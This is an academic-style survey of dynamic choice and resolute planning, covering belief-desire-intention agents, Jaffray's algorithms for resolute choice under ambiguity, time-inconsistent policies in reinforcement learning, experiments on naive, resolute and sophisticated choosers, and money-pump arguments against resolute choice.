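A reply to Bratman's 1992 paper argued that plans would be stable even without habits of reconsideration. Reasoning takes time in any real system, so the system has to schedule its tasks, and its earlier plan stands until it reopens the question. On this account, stability is a by-product of scheduling in both humans and machines.

The reply also rejected Bratman's contrast between people and machines. It argued that neither can use reflection to override every rule that governs their reasoning, so the ability to examine one's own rules doesn't distinguish them.

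The scheduling account explains why an agent doesn't reconsider constantly, but not why an agent that has time to reconsider should decline to. A planner in the Safe and Start example could easily compare 6 with 5 before time 1. Once it has done so, scheduling gives it no reason to continue with its plan. But the account weakens Bratman's suggestion that resolute choice might suit machines better than people. If neither machines nor people can review all of their own rules, a defence of resolute choice that works for one may work for the other.

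### What the agents know about themselves

Unlike sophisticated planners, belief-desire-intention agents mostly do not predict their later choices, but they do record their plans and use that record when reasoning about the future. In the 1988 design, an agent that plans to attend a meeting can arrange the rest of its day on the assumption that it will be there. It assumes this because it decided to go, not because of evidence about how often it attends meetings.

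Rao and Georgeff made some of this self-knowledge explicit. When one of their agents intends something, it believes that it intends it, and it notices every basic action it performs. Under a further axiom, an agent that intends to do a basic action now always tries to do it, though the action may fail.

This axiom greatly reduces the agent's need to predict its own behavior. If the designer guarantees that the agent acts on its intentions and keeps them until they succeed or become impossible, an agent that starts in Safe and Start is almost certain to continue, and it doesn't have to estimate the chance that it will. The guarantee holds only if the software works that way, and this is not assured for language-model agents.

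Predicting one's own success can also cause trouble, as in the Little Nell problem, which the computer scientist Drew McDermott raised in 1982. Nell is in danger and her rescuer plans to save her. Because he has this plan, he predicts that she will be safe. He concludes that she doesn't need rescuing and drops the plan, so she isn't saved.

Rao and Georgeff avoid this by making the prediction conditional. Their agent believes that it will reach its goal if it performs only intended actions and keeps its beliefs. Since success depends on carrying out the plan, the prediction gives the agent no reason to stop. The agent also knows that it may fail if something forces it to act otherwise, but it has no estimate of how likely that is. Rao and Georgeff point out that an agent can't ensure all the conditions in their theorems by itself, because some depend on its environment.

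None of these agents' preferences changed. Holes in Tileworld appeared and disappeared, but the scoring rules stayed the same, and an agent valued points the same way throughout a run. Commitment helped because deliberating took time. An agent that could deliberate instantly would have had no reason to ignore new options. The experiments therefore support Bratman's case for stable plans, but they don't test whether a planner should carry out a plan that its preferences no longer favor.

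The 1988 design could produce resolute behaviour in Safe and Start, but only with a suitable override. Quitting conflicts with the plan to continue, so the filter drops it. If the override reopens a plan only for an option that looks better by at least 2, the agent continues, because quitting is better by only 1 at time 1. To know at time 0 that starting is better than playing safe, the agent would have to know its own threshold and how strong the temptation will be. The threshold would also have to be higher than is needed to save thinking time. An override designed only to save that time would let the agent compare 6 with 5, because the comparison takes almost no thought, and the agent would quit.

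## 1998 to 2026: Computing resolute plans and testing whether people follow them

Rao and Georgeff's agents could keep an intention, but they first needed a way to choose a good one. If a planner obeys expected utility theory, backward induction finds its best plan, and its later preferences never oppose that plan. McClennen defended planners for whom backward induction can select a plan that does worse than another available plan in every possible outcome. Jaffray showed this with an urn example in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013), which first appeared in 1998, and then asked how a computer could find a better plan with a reasonable amount of computation.

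### An urn with unknown odds

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Daniel Ellsberg found that most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite. People seem to dislike bets whose odds they don't know.

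Jaffray modelled this with weights that don't have to add up like probabilities. Suppose the planner gives red a weight of 1/3, its known chance, but gives black and yellow only 1/4 each. The planner values a bet by taking the payoff for losing and adding the extra payoff for winning, multiplied by the weight of winning.

The planner chooses between Up and Down. If it chooses Up, it sees a fair coin land and then bets on the colour of a ball. If it chooses Down, it makes a single bet on the coin and the ball together.

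| Bet | Pays if it wins | Pays if it loses | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, then red (after heads or tails) | 100 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Up, then black (only after heads) | 102 | 2 | 27 |
| Up, then yellow (only after tails) | 102 | 2 | 27 |
| Down: wins on heads with black, or tails with yellow | 101 | 1 | 34.3 |

Down has a known 1/3 chance of winning. The chance of drawing black or yellow is 2/3, and the coin picks one of the two colors, so the mix of black and yellow doesn't affect the chance of winning.

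Backward induction starts after the coin toss, where the planner prefers to bet on red whether the coin lands heads or tails. Up is therefore worth 33.3, and the planner chooses Down. But it could have gone Up and bet on black after heads and yellow after tails. This plan wins in the same cases as Down and pays 1 more whether it wins or loses. Before the toss, the planner values this plan at 35.3. It rejects the plan because it predicts that, after the toss, it would face a bet on one colour with unknown odds and would switch to red.

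A resolute planner goes Up and bets on black after heads, although by then it values black at 27 and red at 33.3.

### Why backward induction stops working

Backward induction, which computer scientists call dynamic programming, is fast because it solves each later choice once and reuses the answer. Reusing it is valid if the rest of the best plan is always the best plan for the remaining problem, a condition called Bellman's principle. Dynamic consistency and separability together guarantee this condition, but the resolute planner gives up separability.

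Jaffray showed the difficulty by changing the part of the tree that follows tails. The planner can now bet on black there instead of yellow, and Down pays nothing. Betting on black after both heads and tails amounts to a bet on black, whose odds are unknown, so the best plan at the start is probably to bet on red after both. The right choice after heads has therefore changed from black to red, even though the part of the tree after heads is the same. A program that uses only that part of the tree can't determine the right choice.

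The obvious remedy is to compare whole plans at the start, but there may be far too many to compare. Suppose a planner chooses between two options five times, with a coin toss after each choice. Backward induction compares two options at each of 341 decision points, whereas comparing whole plans means considering 2³¹ of them, more than two billion.

### How far the later selves cooperate

Jaffray looked for a method that takes less computation than comparing every plan and doesn't require later selves to fully obey the earliest one. He assumed that the planner's successive selves rank their options differently but share the goal of avoiding a dominated plan. One plan dominates another if it does at least as well whatever happens and better in at least one case. Avoiding dominated plans also keeps the planner from paying to avoid free information and protects it from money pumps, which are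 series of trades that are each acceptable by its preferences but together leave it worse off than if it had refused them all.

All three of his procedures start in the same way. The designer makes up several sets of probabilities for the events. For each set, dynamic programming finds the plan with the highest average payoff, which works because averages respect separability. No plan can dominate one found in this way, since a dominating plan would have a higher average. For the urn, some sets of probabilities give these plans:

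| Made-up chances of red, black, yellow | Bet after heads | Bet after tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Black | Yellow |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | Red | Red |
| 30%, 10%, 60% | Red | Yellow |
| 30%, 60%, 10% | Black | Red |

Down never appears, because the black-yellow plan always pays 1 more.

**Justifiable choice** requires the least of the later selves, who promise only to avoid actions that belong to none of the plans on the list. The program deletes those actions and runs backward induction on the rest, using the planner's real preferences. In the urn example this removes Down, so the planner goes Up and bets on red both times. No plan dominates that one, but at the start the planner valued it at 33.3, less than the 34.3 it gave the dominated plan, Down.

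Justifiable choice rules out money pumps and paying to avoid information. It can still lead to a dominated plan, because combining parts of several undominated plans may produce a dominated one. Jaffray gave a counterexample with two opening moves, each followed by a chance event and another choice. Four undominated plans together use every branch of the tree, so the program deletes nothing. Backward induction then combines later choices from two different plans into a dominated plan.

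Under **unlimited cooperation**, the first self must choose one of the listed plans as a whole. Suppose the list contains only the red-yellow and black-red plans. When the tree is solved backwards, the self after heads tentatively picks red from the red-yellow plan, and the self after tails picks red from the black-red plan. Justifiable choice would combine these two picks, which does no harm in this tree but might in others. Unlimited cooperation doesn't allow the combination, so whichever plan the first self chooses, one later self must accept a bet worth 27 instead of 33.3.

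This always produces an undominated plan, provided the later selves accept whatever sacrifice the plan requires, which Jaffray thought unrealistic. The procedure also doesn't always find the plan the planner would like best at the start, because it is limited to plans that contain some later self's tentative choice. If all four plans are on the list, both later selves pick red, so the first self never considers the black-yellow plan.

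Under **limited cooperation**, each later self accepts a course of action worth less than its best option, as long as the difference, or sacrifice, stays within a set limit. In the urn example the sacrifice is 6.3, so a limit of 7 changes nothing. With a limit of 5 and the same two plans on the list, the self after tails rejects the red-yellow plan and the self after heads rejects the black-red plan, which leaves the program with no plan. The designer can then try more sets of probabilities or raise the limit, but a higher limit helps only if the planner will make the larger sacrifice when the time comes.

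### Policies for objectives that change

Control theorists and researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, study the same problem on a larger scale. They look for a policy, a rule that gives an action for every date and state the planner could be in. He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, survey the mathematics of three policies, which correspond to planners Strotz described.

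- The policy fixed at the start is the one that looks best at time 0. The planner follows it throughout, whether a lock or its own resolve holds it there.
- The equilibrium policy is the sophisticated planner's. No later self gains by changing its own action, given that the selves after it follow the policy.
- The naive policy comes from solving the problem afresh at every date and carrying out only the first step of each solution.

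Investors who care about average return and variance face such a problem even if their tastes never change. Suppose a planner values a prospect at its average minus 0.12 times its variance. It can leave now with 2.3 for certain, or stay. If it stays, a coin toss brings it 10 or 0, and it can then take a bet that wins 4 or loses 2 with equal chances. The bet adds 1 on average and has a variance of 9, so after the toss it is worth 1 − 1.08 = −0.08. The planner would refuse it whether it had 10 or 0. From the start, the plans look like this:

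| Plan if it stays | Average | Variance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never take the bet | 5 | 25 | 2 |
| Take the bet only with 0 | 5.5 | 24.75 | 2.53 |
| Take the bet only with 10 | 5.5 | 34.75 | 1.33 |
| Always take the bet | 6 | 34 | 1.92 |

Taking the bet when holding 0 raises the average and slightly reduces the overall spread, because a win moves a poor result closer to the middle. The policy fixed at the start is to stay and take the bet only when holding 0, which is worth 2.53. Under the equilibrium policy, the planner foresees that it would refuse the bet, which makes staying worth 2, so it leaves with 2.3. The naive planner stays because it expects 2.53, but then refuses the bet, so it has given up 2.3 for a prospect worth 2.

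To find the fixed policy, the planner had to compare whole plans, since the variance depends on both results of the toss. For this objective, the planner can instead minimise its average squared distance from a target of 9.67. It then makes the same choices as the fixed policy, and backward induction works again. With 0 in hand, the average squared distance is 93.4 without the bet and 84.1 with it, so the planner bets. With 10 in hand, the distance is 0.1 without the bet and 10.8 with it, so the planner doesn't bet. The planner has to remember only the target, but to set it, the planner must first find the average of the best plan (5.5 here). Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, point out that this technique is hard to extend to other objectives. The general alternative is to enumerate possible courses of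 events, which soon becomes impossible in a random environment.

Impatience that changes over time doesn't create this difficulty. In the choice between Safe and Start, the planner can find its fixed plan by backward induction if it uses its time-0 values throughout. Under those values, continuing is worth 5 and quitting is worth 3. Backward induction fails only for objectives in which the value of one branch depends on what the other branches contain, as it does with the variance and with the weights in the urn example.

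When only impatience changes, the equilibrium policy can take more computation than the resolute plan. Each self judges the future by its own standard, so the program can't simply reuse the values it computed for a later self. Ordinary backward induction with 10 dates and 100 states needs 1,000 values. If the objective depends on both the date and the state from which the planner looks ahead, an equilibrium calculation may need up to 450,000, one for each pair of a present situation and a later one. Lesmana and Pun developed a learning method that settles the actions at the last date first and then works backwards, so that an improvement never undoes one already made.

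In *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, Hu and Zhou (2024) describe what each planner has to solve in a simple gambling problem. Before each round, the gambler chooses a probability of stopping. Each round played raises or lowers the gambler's winnings by one with equal probability. With five rounds, the gambler has a choice at 15 combinations of round and winnings.

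| Policy | What the gambler solves | What the gambler must store |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the start | One problem with 15 unknowns | An action for each of the 15 points |
| Naive | A new problem before each round, with 15, 10, 6, 3 and then 1 unknowns | Nothing from one round to the next |
| Equilibrium | 15 problems with one unknown each, last round first | An action for each of the 15 points |

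The naive gambler needs the least memory but has to keep solving problems until the game ends. A gambler with a fixed policy solves the largest problem once and then only looks up the answer.

### When the naive policy does better

The naive planner did worse than the sophisticated one in Safe and Start, but this isn't always the case. He and Zhou caution that there may be no common standard for ranking the policies, and cite a 1999 result by the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin in which a naive agent does better in the long run.

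For example, a planner can collect a reward once, at any of four dates. The reward is 4 at date 0, 6 at date 1, 10 at date 2 and 16 at date 3. The planner discounts as in Safe and Start, so it counts any later reward at half value.

The fixed policy is to wait for the 16, which is worth 8 at date 0. The naive planner wrongly believes it will hold out for the 16, so it waits at dates 0 and 1, when it compares 4 and then 6 with 8. At date 2 it takes the 10, because the 16 is still worth only 8. The sophisticated planner foresees that it would take the 10 at date 2. At date 1 that 10 is worth only 5, so it would take the 6 instead. At date 0 the 6 is worth only 3, so it takes the 4 immediately. Valued at date 0, the naive planner's 10 is worth 5, which is more than the sophisticated planner's 4.

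Hu and Zhou describe a way to turn a naive planner into a sophisticated one. After each round of play, the planner sees what it did and assumes that its later selves will do the same next time. With T periods, its behaviour matches the equilibrium policy after at most T − 1 rounds, and they use the number of rounds needed as a measure of how inconsistent the preferences are. In the example with four rewards, the planner takes 10 in the first round, 6 in the second and 4 in the third, so its reward falls by more than half as it learns to predict its own behaviour accurately.

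Later selves may also agree that the equilibrium policy is poor. In *Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?*, Zhang (2023) constructed a continuous-time problem whose only equilibrium policy is to do nothing, which has a cost of 0. Another policy has a cost below 0 when judged from every moment before the end, but it isn't an equilibrium because at some moments the self in charge would gain by departing from it for an instant. Zhang argued that non-cooperation makes sense between strangers who don't trust each other, but that a single agent has no such reason to play against itself.

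The naive policy is also vulnerable to this. In a companion example, a planner always wants to do nothing now and steadily more later. At each time t it wants its action at a later time s to be 2(s − t), and it tries to minimize the total gap between what it does and what it wanted. The naive planner never acts, because the desired action for the present moment is always 0. With an end date T, the total gap judged from time t is (T − t)². If the planner instead always acted at a level equal to the time remaining, the gap would be 5/6 of that at every t. A sophisticated planner also does nothing, because it knows its later selves won't act and so has no reason to act now.

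Lesmana and Pun still prefer equilibrium policies for many artificial agents. They argue that over a long horizon, events may drift from what the agent expected, and that an agent acting for a person should keep its plan open to re-evaluation. But a fixed policy has an action for every state in the model, so it covers ordinary chance events, and an event outside the model can disrupt either policy. In a footnote, they limit the claimed robustness of equilibrium policies to changes in the agent's objectives and exclude surprises from the environment. The need to respond to new information therefore favours replanning, but doesn't by itself favour the equilibrium policy over the fixed one.

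### Which kind of planner people are

Economists began testing these models with real money in the 1990s. In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) gave different groups different versions of the common-ratio problem. The groups' choices violated timing independence, the principle that it makes no difference whether someone commits to a choice before a chance move or makes it afterwards. A resolute planner would satisfy this principle, so not everyone in the experiment can have been resolute. But each person saw only one version, so the comparison can't show who was naive and who was sophisticated.

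To sort individuals, Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, gave 50 students at the University of York 12 decision trees each. One was the common-ratio tree with a ticket, but using new prizes. Its final choice was between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50, and the ticket paid £31 or £1. The other trees presented similar options in a different order or in a single choice.

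Choices alone don't reveal what someone expected to do, so the experimenters also had students bid for each tree. They formed groups of five and gave everyone £20. After bidding, the students played all 12 trees, and each group then drew one tree at random. The highest bidder for that tree paid the second-highest bid and received whatever they had won when they played it. Suppose someone has the common-ratio preferences and faces a tree in which they may reach the choice between £30 and the gamble. Naive and resolute choosers both bid as if they will gamble, but if they reach the choice, the naive chooser takes the £30 and the resolute chooser gambles. A sophisticated chooser bids less, knowing that they will take the £30.

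Hey and Lotito note that people asked the same question twice give different answers about 25% to 35% of the time, so they fitted each model to all 24 of a student's choices and bids and assigned the student to the model that fitted best. The naive model fitted 25 students best, the resolute model 20 and the sophisticated model 5. Among the 28 students who clearly departed from expected utility theory, the numbers were 15, 12 and 1. Some of these assignments were uncertain. In the case they work through, the student had a 63% probability of being naive, 31% of being sophisticated and 6% of being resolute.

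In *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Panaccione (2009) used a simpler task with 71 participants in Rome. In each of 27 problems, a participant divided €40 between Left and Right, knowing the chance of each. A random draw picked one side, and the participant divided the money on that side between two further options before a final draw. The experimenters paid out on one problem chosen at random.

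They added a fourth type, "myopic", who treats the present decision as if it were the last. McClennen used the same word for the naive planner. The table shows what each type would do if every chance of Left were 60%, for someone moderately averse to risk who gives too much weight to small chances of the better outcomes.

| Type | Amount on Left at first (€) | Amount on Left again, if the draw picks Left (€) |
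|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 25.55 | 18.33 |
| Naive | 25.55 | 12.78 |
| Sophisticated | 20.00 | 10.00 |
| Treats each decision as the last | 20.00 | 10.00 |

In this problem, the sophisticated type makes the same choices as the type who never looks ahead. The resolute and naive types differ only if the draw comes up Left. Problems with other probabilities distinguish the types better, so the experiment needed many of them.

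| Study | People | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute | Each decision as the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito | 50 | 25 (50%) | 5 (10%) | 20 (40%) | Not tested |
| Hey and Panaccione | 71 | 9 (13%) | 16 (23%) | 39 (55%) | 7 (10%) |

The percentages from the Rome experiment are uncertain because no type fitted significantly better than all the others for 35 of the 71 participants. Of the other 36, 61% were classified as resolute. The unclear cases arise partly because all four types behave alike if they follow expected utility theory, so the best-fitting type is a matter of chance. Of the 35 participants whose choices differed significantly from expected utility theory, 24 were classified as resolute and 7 as sophisticated.

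### Resolve, habit and inattention

The Rome experiment deals fairly well with one habit that could be mistaken for resolve, which is dividing money in proportion to the chances. Someone with this habit would put €24 of €40 on Left if its chance is 60%, then €16.80 of that on Left again if its chance is 70%. Hey and Panaccione point out that this rule gives the same choices as expected utility theory with a logarithmic utility function. A person who used it would keep to their original division without any resolve, and the data can't distinguish them from a careful maximiser. But they would rarely be among the 35 subjects who departed from expected utility theory, the group with the highest share of resolute people.

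Inattention is also unlikely to explain most of the resolute choices. The second screen opened with a random division of the money, and participants had to wait 15 seconds before they could confirm it. Anyone who left the slider alone would have confirmed that random division instead of the one they favoured at the start. The experimenters also simulated 100 people of each type, with moderate departures from expected utility theory and fairly precise choices. Their method correctly classified every naive and resolute person and 97% of the sophisticated ones, but it misclassified 12% of those who treated each decision as the last as resolute. It would probably do worse with people who choose less consistently.

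Neither experiment can show that the resolute participants were holding themselves to a plan. Machina's planner, who counts the risks already run, would make the same choices without any resolve, and so would someone who cares only about the probabilities of the final outcomes. Asking people for their plans wouldn't show it either. Hey and Lotito explain that people have no incentive to report a plan honestly unless they must carry it out, and that the question may itself prompt them to plan. Making them carry it out would turn the task into one of precommitment. Hey and Lotito were surprised to find so many resolute students and suspected that their own procedure was the cause. The students had 15 minutes to practise and bid on each set of four trees, which may have been long enough to work out a plan and see that it was worth keeping.

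Another difficulty is that the bids reveal expectations only if people value a decision tree by the probabilities of its final outcomes. In *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, Hey and Paradiso found that people put different values on strategically equivalent problems that differed only in when the uncertainty was resolved. A low bid might therefore reflect a dislike of waiting for news rather than an expectation of changing one's mind. *When Allais meets Ulysses*, a later experiment, found that how far people depart from multiplying the probabilities of successive stages depends on the size of those probabilities.

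Lotito's game between a morning self and an evening self avoids some of this, because naive and resolute planners reach different outcomes in it. A naive planner continues in the morning, hoping to stop the next morning, and continues in the evening, hoping never to stop. The next morning it stops, whereas a resolute planner continues to the end. Failing to look ahead therefore can't by itself explain why someone reaches the end.

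Experiments with unknown odds have given different results. Georgalos (2016) used a portfolio task in which participants could see that nobody was manipulating the odds. Among those who were not neutral towards unknown odds, most were sophisticated and only a few were naive or resolute. *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, by Caferra, Hey and colleagues, also used unknown odds, and put people who follow expected utility theory in a separate category. If most people who dislike unknown odds are sophisticated, most of them are at risk in Jaffray's urn, where foreseeing the switch to red leads the planner to choose Down.

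## 1992 to 2022: The case against resolute choice

Hey and Lotito's experiments suggest that some people carry out plans they would reject in a fresh choice. McClennen's critics think doing so is irrational. Much of the dispute concerns money pumps, which defenders of expected utility theory use to argue that certain preferences are irrational. A planner that keeps its plans can avoid money pumps that would exploit a sophisticated planner, so defenders of the theory have to explain what is wrong with avoiding them that way.

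### A dean with three contracts

*Money-Pump Arguments*, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), retells the first money pump, which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955. A university dean can offer a new recruit a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The recruit prefers the full professorship to the associate one, and the associate to the assistant one, because in each case the greater prestige makes up for slightly lower pay. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because it pays much more. She starts with the contract for the full professorship, and the dean charges her $20 for each exchange.

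| Trade | She gives up | She gets | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full professorship | Assistant professorship | $20 |
| 2 | Assistant professorship | Associate professorship | $40 |
| 3 | Associate professorship | Full professorship | $60 |

She accepts every trade because she prefers each new contract to the one she holds by more than $20. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

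People can develop cyclic preferences without being confused. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes someone choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a blue and a green ball. This person can tell two shades of a colour apart only if the shades differ enough. In each comparison between two boxes, only one colour of ball looks different to them. They prefer the second box to the first for its blue ball, the third to the second for its green ball, and the first to the third for its red ball.

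If the recruit knows in advance what the dean will offer, she can work backwards. Once she held the associate contract, she would pay for the full one, so the second trade would lead to the full professorship at a cost of $60. She would rather have the assistant professorship at a cost of $20, so she makes one trade and stops. McClennen accepted in 1990 that a sophisticated planner escapes the pump this way.

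Rabinowicz found a money pump that still works against her. Suppose the dean persists, making three offers in all and repeating any that she refuses. She will accept the last offer whatever she holds, because nothing follows it. Knowing this, she will accept the one before it too. At the start, then, accepting leads to three trades and refusing leads to two. Two trades would leave her with the associate professorship and $40 poorer. Three would leave her with the full professorship and $60 poorer, which she prefers, so she pays every time. Rabinowicz proved that the result holds for any number of offers, as long as the payments never reverse her preferences.

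A weak point in this reasoning is that the recruit must trust her later rationality even at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson avoids this with a money pump in which the recruit pays at the start. With the dean's contracts, this pump has three offers, and accepting any of them ends the talks.

| Offer | If she accepts | What she expects if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
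| 1. Pay $20 to end the talks now | Full professorship, less $20 | Associate professorship |
| 2. Switch to the associate contract for free | Associate professorship | Assistant professorship |
| 3. Switch to the assistant contract for free | Assistant professorship | Full professorship |

In each row she prefers what she gets by accepting, so she pays $20 for a contract she could have kept for nothing. To show this, Gustafsson assumes only that she trusts her own rationality as long as she has made no mistake. Suppose she could refuse the first two offers without making a mistake. She would then expect to take the assistant contract at the end, so refusing the associate contract would have been a mistake. So if she refused the first offer, she would accept the second, which makes refusing the first a mistake. A longer version in *Money-Pump Arguments* costs her more than $1 million.

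### How a resolute recruit keeps her money

A resolute recruit compares all the outcomes she could reach, picks one and follows the plan that leads to it. She would never pick the full professorship less $20, because she can have it without paying. So she can plan to refuse every offer and keep her contract, and the same plan works against the persistent dean.

A resolute planner first needs a plan worth adopting, but if her preferences form a cycle, she prefers some other contract to each one she could choose. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if at least one option is still worth choosing from the whole set, and vicious if none is. If her cycle is vicious, she has no plan worth adopting. McClennen avoided this problem by assuming that any acceptable way of evaluating options leaves something to choose. The rule that forbids covered options, which limits how far the self-torturer may go, would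 leave her something to choose here. It rules out paying for the full professorship and permits any of the three contracts.

The resolute agent faces a hard choice at the third offer in Gustafsson's pump. She prefers the assistant contract to the one she holds, but her plan requires her to refuse it. Her resolve has already saved her the $20, so if she gave in now, she would leave with a contract she likes better and would have paid nothing. She is much like the planner in Kavka's toxin puzzle, who already has the million dollars and has only the illness left to face.

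Gustafsson thinks that resolute choice looks plausible only until someone explains how it works. He distinguishes six explanations.

| Approach | What happens at the third offer |
|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | She prefers the assistant contract but follows her plan |
| Revision | Adopting the plan changed her preferences, so she wants to refuse |
| Constraint | Adopting the plan removed her ability to accept |
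| Second-order | She prefers the assistant contract, but a further preference for steadfastness moves her to refuse |
| Fine-grained | She prefers a full professorship kept as planned to an assistant professorship gained by breaking the plan |
| Conservative | She follows her plan unless she prefers to deviate, so here she accepts |

Rabinowicz notes that McClennen moved between several of these. In his 1990 book, McClennen favoured revision. In 1997 he thought the answer would combine revised preferences, lost options and second-order preferences, but admitted, "I have not yet worked out an account that I find fully satisfactory."

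### Acting against a preference

Gustafsson objects to the counter-preferential approach on the ground that, in decision theory, the description of an outcome should include everything the recruit cares about. Her overall preference therefore already reflects all her reasons. If she still prefers the assistant contract, she has no reason left that could justify refusing it. The philosopher Katie Steele had made similar arguments in 2007 and 2018.

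By Gauthier's test, the recruit is justified in keeping her plan, because it gets her the full professorship for nothing, while without a plan she would have paid $20 for it. Gustafsson replies, as Bratman had, that this comparison gave her a good reason to adopt the plan but no longer applies by the third offer. At that point the alternative to keeping the plan is the assistant contract, which she prefers.

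Gustafsson's reply seems right in the recruit's case. A defender of resolute choice could say that the third offer is still part of one large choice among all the outcomes, in which the full professorship was acceptable. This denies separability, as McClennen was willing to do, but it doesn't explain what she gains by leaving with a contract she likes less.

The objection is weaker if the plan involves risk. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), Thoma asks which of a planner's attitudes set its aims. She discusses an agent with Allais preferences, but her argument applies equally to the common-ratio planner, which plans to take an 80% chance of 4,000 and later prefers a certain 3,000.

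If a planner's aims at each moment include its preferences among the lotteries still open to it, it should take the 3,000 once the chance move has gone well, and resolve would be a mistake. But then nobody can fault the sophisticated planner for ending up with a prospect it disliked at the start, because it served its aims at every step. Oddly, on this standard a planner with a strong enough taste for certainty could also rationally choose a sure 1 over a coin toss between 2 and 3, although the toss pays more whichever way it lands.

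If only the final amounts matter, and lotteries are means of getting them, then the amounts alone don't settle how much risk to run. Thoma's example is the Cookie Monster, who cares only about how many cookies it eats. It could keep 40 cookies or trade them for a coin toss that might win it 100, and neither choice looks irrational. Thoma draws on the philosopher Lara Buchak, who holds that people with the same aims may reasonably differ, within limits, in how much risk they take to achieve them. Gustafsson lists Buchak, with Gauthier, as a source for the counter-preferential approach.

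If Thoma is right, a planner that gambles instead of taking 3,000 acts against one of its preferences, but not one that sets its aims. The gamble is worth 3,200 on average, so taking it is hardly reckless. Refusing to gamble can even be a mistake. If a sophisticated planner can pay 10 before the chance move to bind itself to the gamble, it will. In every case, it then ends up 10 worse off than if it had kept its money and gambled anyway.

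The decision theorist Teddy Seidenfeld has argued that a sophisticated planner shouldn't be blamed for missing the cheaper course, because it knows it would take the 3,000 and so that course isn't available to it. Thoma answers that the course is unavailable only because the planner is sophisticated, and that if only outcomes matter, nothing requires it to be sophisticated.

So where risk is the only thing that counts against the plan, the charge of irrationality depends on assuming that a planner should judge only the lotteries still ahead of it. This assumption is close to separability, which the resolute planner rejects. Thoma doesn't extend her defence to choices between certain outcomes. A person who resists temptation by taking what they currently think is the worse outcome still seems irrational to her. By the same reasoning, her argument doesn't cover the recruit, or the planner that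 prefers to quit in Safe and Start.

### Changing the planner or changing the problem

If adopting the plan changes the recruit's preferences, she isn't acting against them when she refuses the assistant contract. Gustafsson replies that if she has to change her preferences to avoid exploitation, her original preferences must have been irrational. In his words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". He doesn't think evidence that real people refuse to be pumped repeatedly undermines these arguments, because people who revise their preferences to avoid being pumped have learned the arguments' lesson.

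This is a good defence of the money-pump argument, but not a criticism of resolve. It suggests the recruit shouldn't have had cyclic preferences, and leaves open whether someone with better preferences should keep a plan.

Gustafsson also argues that revision changes the decision problem. A decision tree should contain every option, so if the recruit can refuse the dean's first offer either with or without changing her preferences, the tree needs another branch. If she revises her preferences, she therefore escapes a different problem from the one the dean set.

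Rabinowicz had already considered and rejected this kind of objection. He thought it would succeed if adopting and following a plan were a single decision. But the recruit has to decide again at every offer and can deviate each time, so the tree already contains all her choices.

His answer doesn't help the constraint approach, on which she can no longer deviate from her plan. Gustafsson finds that approach implausible because people who have made a plan can clearly still break it. If adopting a plan did remove her later options, it would be precommitment, which changes the decision tree.

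In a further argument, Gustafsson accepts the extra branch but supposes that changing her preferences, or binding herself, would cost the recruit the equivalent of $50. She would then do better to pay the dean $20. This is enough for Gustafsson's purpose, because he needs only one possible situation in which someone with cyclic preferences pays for what they could have kept. But the argument gives no reason to avoid resolve when it costs nothing.

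Etchart-Vincent doubts that money pumps are much of a worry in practice, because many exploiters competing for the same victim would drive the amount each could extract towards zero. Gustafsson's conclusion is about the structure of the victim's preferences, so it doesn't depend on how much the victim loses.

### Caring about having kept the plan

The second-order approach keeps the recruit's preference for the assistant contract and adds a preference for being steadfast. Steele and Gustafsson object that if steadfastness matters enough to her to decide what she does, it belongs in her overall preferences, which are the ones the axioms govern.

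The fine-grained approach treats keeping or breaking a plan as part of the outcome. The recruit then compares a full professorship kept as planned with an assistant professorship gained by breaking a plan, rather than just two contracts. Gustafsson finds versions of this approach in Machina's work and in a later article by McClennen.

Rabinowicz noticed that a strictly resolute planner needs something like it. Suppose the recruit plans to accept the persistent dean's first two offers and refuse the third, so that she ends up with the associate contract. She could get the same contract at the same price by refusing the second offer and accepting it when he repeats it. She has a reason to stick to her original timing only if she cares how she reaches the outcome as well as what it is.

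To stop planners from excusing any behaviour by redescribing outcomes, Gustafsson counts two outcomes as different only if a rational person could prefer one to the other. The dispute is then about whether a rational person could care about having kept a plan. Gustafsson thinks not, and cites the philosopher John Broome, who argued in 1992 that having decided to do something doesn't in itself give a person a reason to do it. The recruit planned to refuse everything so that she wouldn't have to pay $20. By the third offer she no longer faces that risk, so her reason for the plan is gone.

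Gustafsson treats a wish not to be pumped in the same way. In the dean's original scheme, after two trades the recruit holds the associate contract and can pay another $20 to return to the full professorship. She might refuse because paying would complete the pump. But she has already lost the chance to keep her first contract for nothing, which Gustafsson calls a sunk cost. He thinks it is irrational to pay for something one could keep for free, but not necessarily once that option is gone.

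The mother in Machina's example, who refuses to toss the coin again, passes the test because it is reasonable to care about fairness. Gustafsson counts fairness as part of the outcome, as Hammond's wider notion of a consequence allows. He therefore denies that her refusal shows it is rational to consider branches that can no longer happen.

Broome's argument depends on separability more than the others do. He claims that a past decision stops mattering once the reasons for it have lapsed, which amounts to saying that only what can still happen should count. Gustafsson acknowledges that limiting what people may rationally care about goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice. Bratman would reject this limit, since he thinks people have good reason to care about governing their own lives over time. But even he would not tell the recruit to refuse the third offer, because she would regret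 having turned down the contract she prefers.

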